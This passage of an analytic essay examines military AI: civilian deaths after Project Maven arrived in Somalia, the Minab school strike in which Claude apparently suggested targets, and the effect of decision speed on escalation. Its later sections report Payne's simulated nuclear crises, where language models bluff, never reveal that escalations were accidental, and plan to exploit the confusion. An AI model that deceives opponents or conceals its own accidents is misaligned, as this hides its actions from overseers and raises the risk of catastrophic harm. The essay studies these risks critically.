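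Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

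Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. One would expect more strikes from a system meant to find targets faster, but Maven was not the only change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and his administration had loosened the rules protecting civilians and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

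The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the analysis has no comparison group of similar strikes without it. So the analysis can't show that Maven caused the deaths, or how many people would have died without it. The rise in harm per strike counts against Palantir's claim that the technology protects civilians, because better targeting should have reduced that harm. But the looser rules could also explain the rise.

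### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to Egypt Independent, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

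American intelligence databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* points out that the land had once belonged to a Guard compound, and that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base together inside it. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

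At least one American analyst noticed the changes years before the strike. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says that investigators found two central failures: colleagues missed the analyst's note, and the relevant computer systems were not connected. This is friction in the narrow sense, because the organisation had the information but it never reached the people who needed it.

Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It remains unclear what either system did with this site.

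Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the strike. Semafor reports that specialists can compare satellite images to look for changes, but military experts did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison. Without it, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The people who approved the strike may therefore have relied on the same record as the software.

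Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that by July the administration had neither released them nor directly accepted blame. The fullest account of AI's role comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the failures as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan adds staffing cuts to this list.

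Erfan's headline nevertheless says that the Pentagon blames AI, while Semafor's sources blame humans. It is well established that the record was outdated and that the site had visibly changed, but whether the strike would have happened without AI is disputed. Crootof's earlier cases make it easy to believe that an outdated record could mislead a staff with no AI. AI may still have contributed by multiplying the targets and so leaving less time to check each one. If a proper check took one hour, 1,000 targets would keep 125 people busy for an eight-hour shift. Without the review, outsiders can't tell whether a slower process would have included a proper check.

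Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI for this makes some sense, because comparing old and new photographs of every site on a long list is tedious, and software could flag a new wall or a playground for a person to examine. But the software would need recent images and the analysts' notes, because a check against the old database would have confirmed that the school was a military base.

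## Decision speed, misjudgment and escalation

Checking a target against recent images takes time, and armed forces at war usually try to save it. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side with a faster loop can act before its opponent has understood the previous move. AI can speed up several parts of the loop at once, and some analysts fear this will make a crisis between armed states harder to control.

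### From a shorter loop to an unintended war

The danger begins when one state automates part of its warning or targeting system so that it can act first. Its rival can't risk being slower and does the same. If both succeed, neither has gained an advantage in relative friction, but both have less time to check a report or work out what the other intends. Then a sensor misidentifies a flock of birds as aircraft, or a unit fires without orders, and one side sees an attack and responds before the other can explain.

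Time to check an alarm matters because real attacks are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a thousand, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. A state that responds immediately is acting on that 9% chance. If it waits and a second, independent system with the same error rate confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 91%.

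James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks armies have misread Boyd by concentrating on speed. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson 2022), he argues that the important part of the loop is orientation, in which people use experience and context to make sense of what they observe. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as incoming missiles. Petrov judged the alarm to be false, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

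Johnson cites research showing that people defer to machines more when they are doing demanding tasks under stress and time pressure. This automation bias is therefore likely to be strongest in the crises where a false alarm would do the most damage. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's automated system misidentified a friendly aircraft. The battery's operators failed to correct the error, and a US Navy F-18 pilot died.

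Johnson argues that restricting AI to minor battlefield decisions would not contain the problem, because minor decisions can have large consequences. A junior officer in a hurry might change the software's settings or launch a countermeasure that conflicts with what the government wants. Better screens would also tempt generals to direct small units from afar, leaving junior officers with less practice making their own judgments and less chance to object. His argument is mostly theoretical and concerns the narrow AI of 2022. But the part about time pressure depends on human weaknesses, which better software does not remove.

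Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) credits the defence analyst Paul Scharre's books *Army of None* (2018) and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) with a similar warning about the risks when algorithms outpace human deliberation.

### Clausewitz on why wars pause

In the first chapter of *On War*, Clausewitz asks why fighting ever stops. If waiting benefits one side, acting now should benefit the other, so one side should always want to act. Part of his answer is that defence is stronger than attack, so a side may be strong enough to hold its ground but too weak to advance. Another part is that a commander fully knows only his own situation, and may believe the enemy has the advantage when his own side does.

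Clausewitz admits that misjudging an enemy's strength can also lead to rash attacks. But he thinks people are more inclined to overestimate that strength than to underestimate it, so ignorance generally delays and moderates war. Pauses also give the weaker side time to recover.

Removing friction may therefore make an attack more likely, because a commander who can see that the enemy is weak has less reason to wait. But friction restrains commanders only when overestimating the enemy makes them cautious. If each side fears a surprise nuclear strike, overestimating the enemy's readiness is a reason to strike immediately. Better information would then make war less likely, if it came in time and leaders believed it.

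### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

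On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of 30 moves from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the moves but not their numerical values. In general, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

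Payne added random accidents to simulate the fog of war. They could affect any action from "nuclear signaling" upwards, a level that begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The chance of an accident was 5, 10 or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

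With a 10% chance of an accident per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%, and with 15% it is 80%. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games (86%).

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure covers every action from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the actions above that level are threats, so it may slightly overstate actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

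GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually after showing restraint, and won six of eight with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so these games tested what a model does when it is about to lose rather than whether deciding in a hurry causes escalation. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

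In the experiment, no model told its opponent after an accident that the escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents gave it "a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it unpredictable. The opponents treated accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

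The opponents had some reason for suspicion, since the models often deliberately did more than they had announced. An honest explanation might not have helped much, because a player that had attacked on purpose could have said the same thing.

### What the accident rule did to the results

The accident rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one rung below all-out war. In another, it chose several tactical strikes, three rungs below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The rule raised both choices to all-out war, and the games ended before the models could explain or back down. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario where it had been told that the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

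Payne says clearly that the two wars were accidents, but he still counts them in his table of the levels each model reached, which shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14% of its games and Gemini in 7%. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In the game with the tactical strikes, it chose exactly the action it had announced, and an accident escalated that action to all-out war. Payne nevertheless lists the turn as an example of the model exploiting its reputation by sending a lower signal and then going to all-out war.

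A more serious problem is that, under Payne's rule, accidents could only escalate the conflict. In *On War*, friction mostly makes action slower and weaker, as when Clausewitz's traveller arrives late. In a real crisis, an order may arrive too late or a missile may fail to launch. The rule left out all such failures, so Payne's results can't show whether friction makes escalation more likely on balance. It also gave more accidents to models that rated the risk of miscalculation as high, which penalised them for recognising the danger.

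Testing accidents that escalate was still reasonable, because they are the most likely to start a war. The finding that the models did not mention their accidents is useful however often accidents happen in reality, but the total amount of escalation is much harder to interpret.

### Do these games predict anything?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who use wargames to study nuclear crises, object to reading such results as forecasts. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie 2026), they call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargaming. Wargames are used to study human judgment under pressure, including the reasons players give afterwards for their decisions, whereas games between models provide data about models. Because the models are opaque, it is also hard to find out why they acted as they did.

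Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation, which they present as plausible but don't claim to have shown. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires enemies to believe them, and they tend to keep their doubts to private meetings. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a misleadingly aggressive version of how leaders think.

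Panda and Reddie's objection is convincing against using Payne's games to predict what human leaders would do. It has less force if officers ask a language model for advice, because the model's own tendencies then matter, wherever they came from. Both accept that the games can reveal those tendencies.

Earlier experiments also found escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with the scenario.

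Models chose more restrained options in a larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

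Repetition explains part of the difference from Payne's results. His games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both players. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one, still far below Payne's 95%. Payne's models also faced escalating opponents, under rules that rewarded further escalation, whereas each question in the benchmark stood alone.

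Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not discover this. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

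### Slower procedures and human approval

The obvious remedy is to slow decisions where a mistake would be worst. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes clear rules on how commanders may use AI, mandatory human verification of lethal actions, and independent boards to investigate every failure that involves AI. The boards could help prevent a repeat, but they can't stop an escalation already under way. Human verification could stop one if the person doing it has enough time and information that doesn't come from the AI.

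Human approval doesn't guarantee sound judgment. Humans approved the strike on the school in Minab. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If an officer sees only what the software has selected, the software has already shaped the decision. Refusing may also feel riskier than approving when the screen shows an attack that will arrive within minutes.

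Slower procedures can also be dangerous. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a committee to approve firing, and a state that responds more slowly than its rival may lose forces it could have saved. This is a reason to treat defensive fire at an incoming missile differently from a strike on another country's territory. The distinction is harder to keep when the defensive weapon might hit a crewed aircraft, as the Patriot did.

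Faster analysis can also give people more time to decide. Suppose a government has 20 minutes to respond to a missile warning, and its staff need 12 minutes to establish what the sensors show. If AI does that work in two minutes, the leaders have 18 minutes to think instead of eight. They could use the extra time to call the other government. AI could also run a second check on the alarm when hurried staff would skip it.

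This argument is strongest when neither side controls the time limit, as with a missile's flight time, and weaker when each side is racing to strike first. In a race, a government that saves ten minutes may attack ten minutes earlier, and its rival will plan for that. Both sides have to hold back if the extra time is to be kept for deliberation, and each needs some reason to believe the other will.

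Governments have taken only small steps in that direction. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, after returning from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement requires a human to be involved without specifying how much time that person should have.
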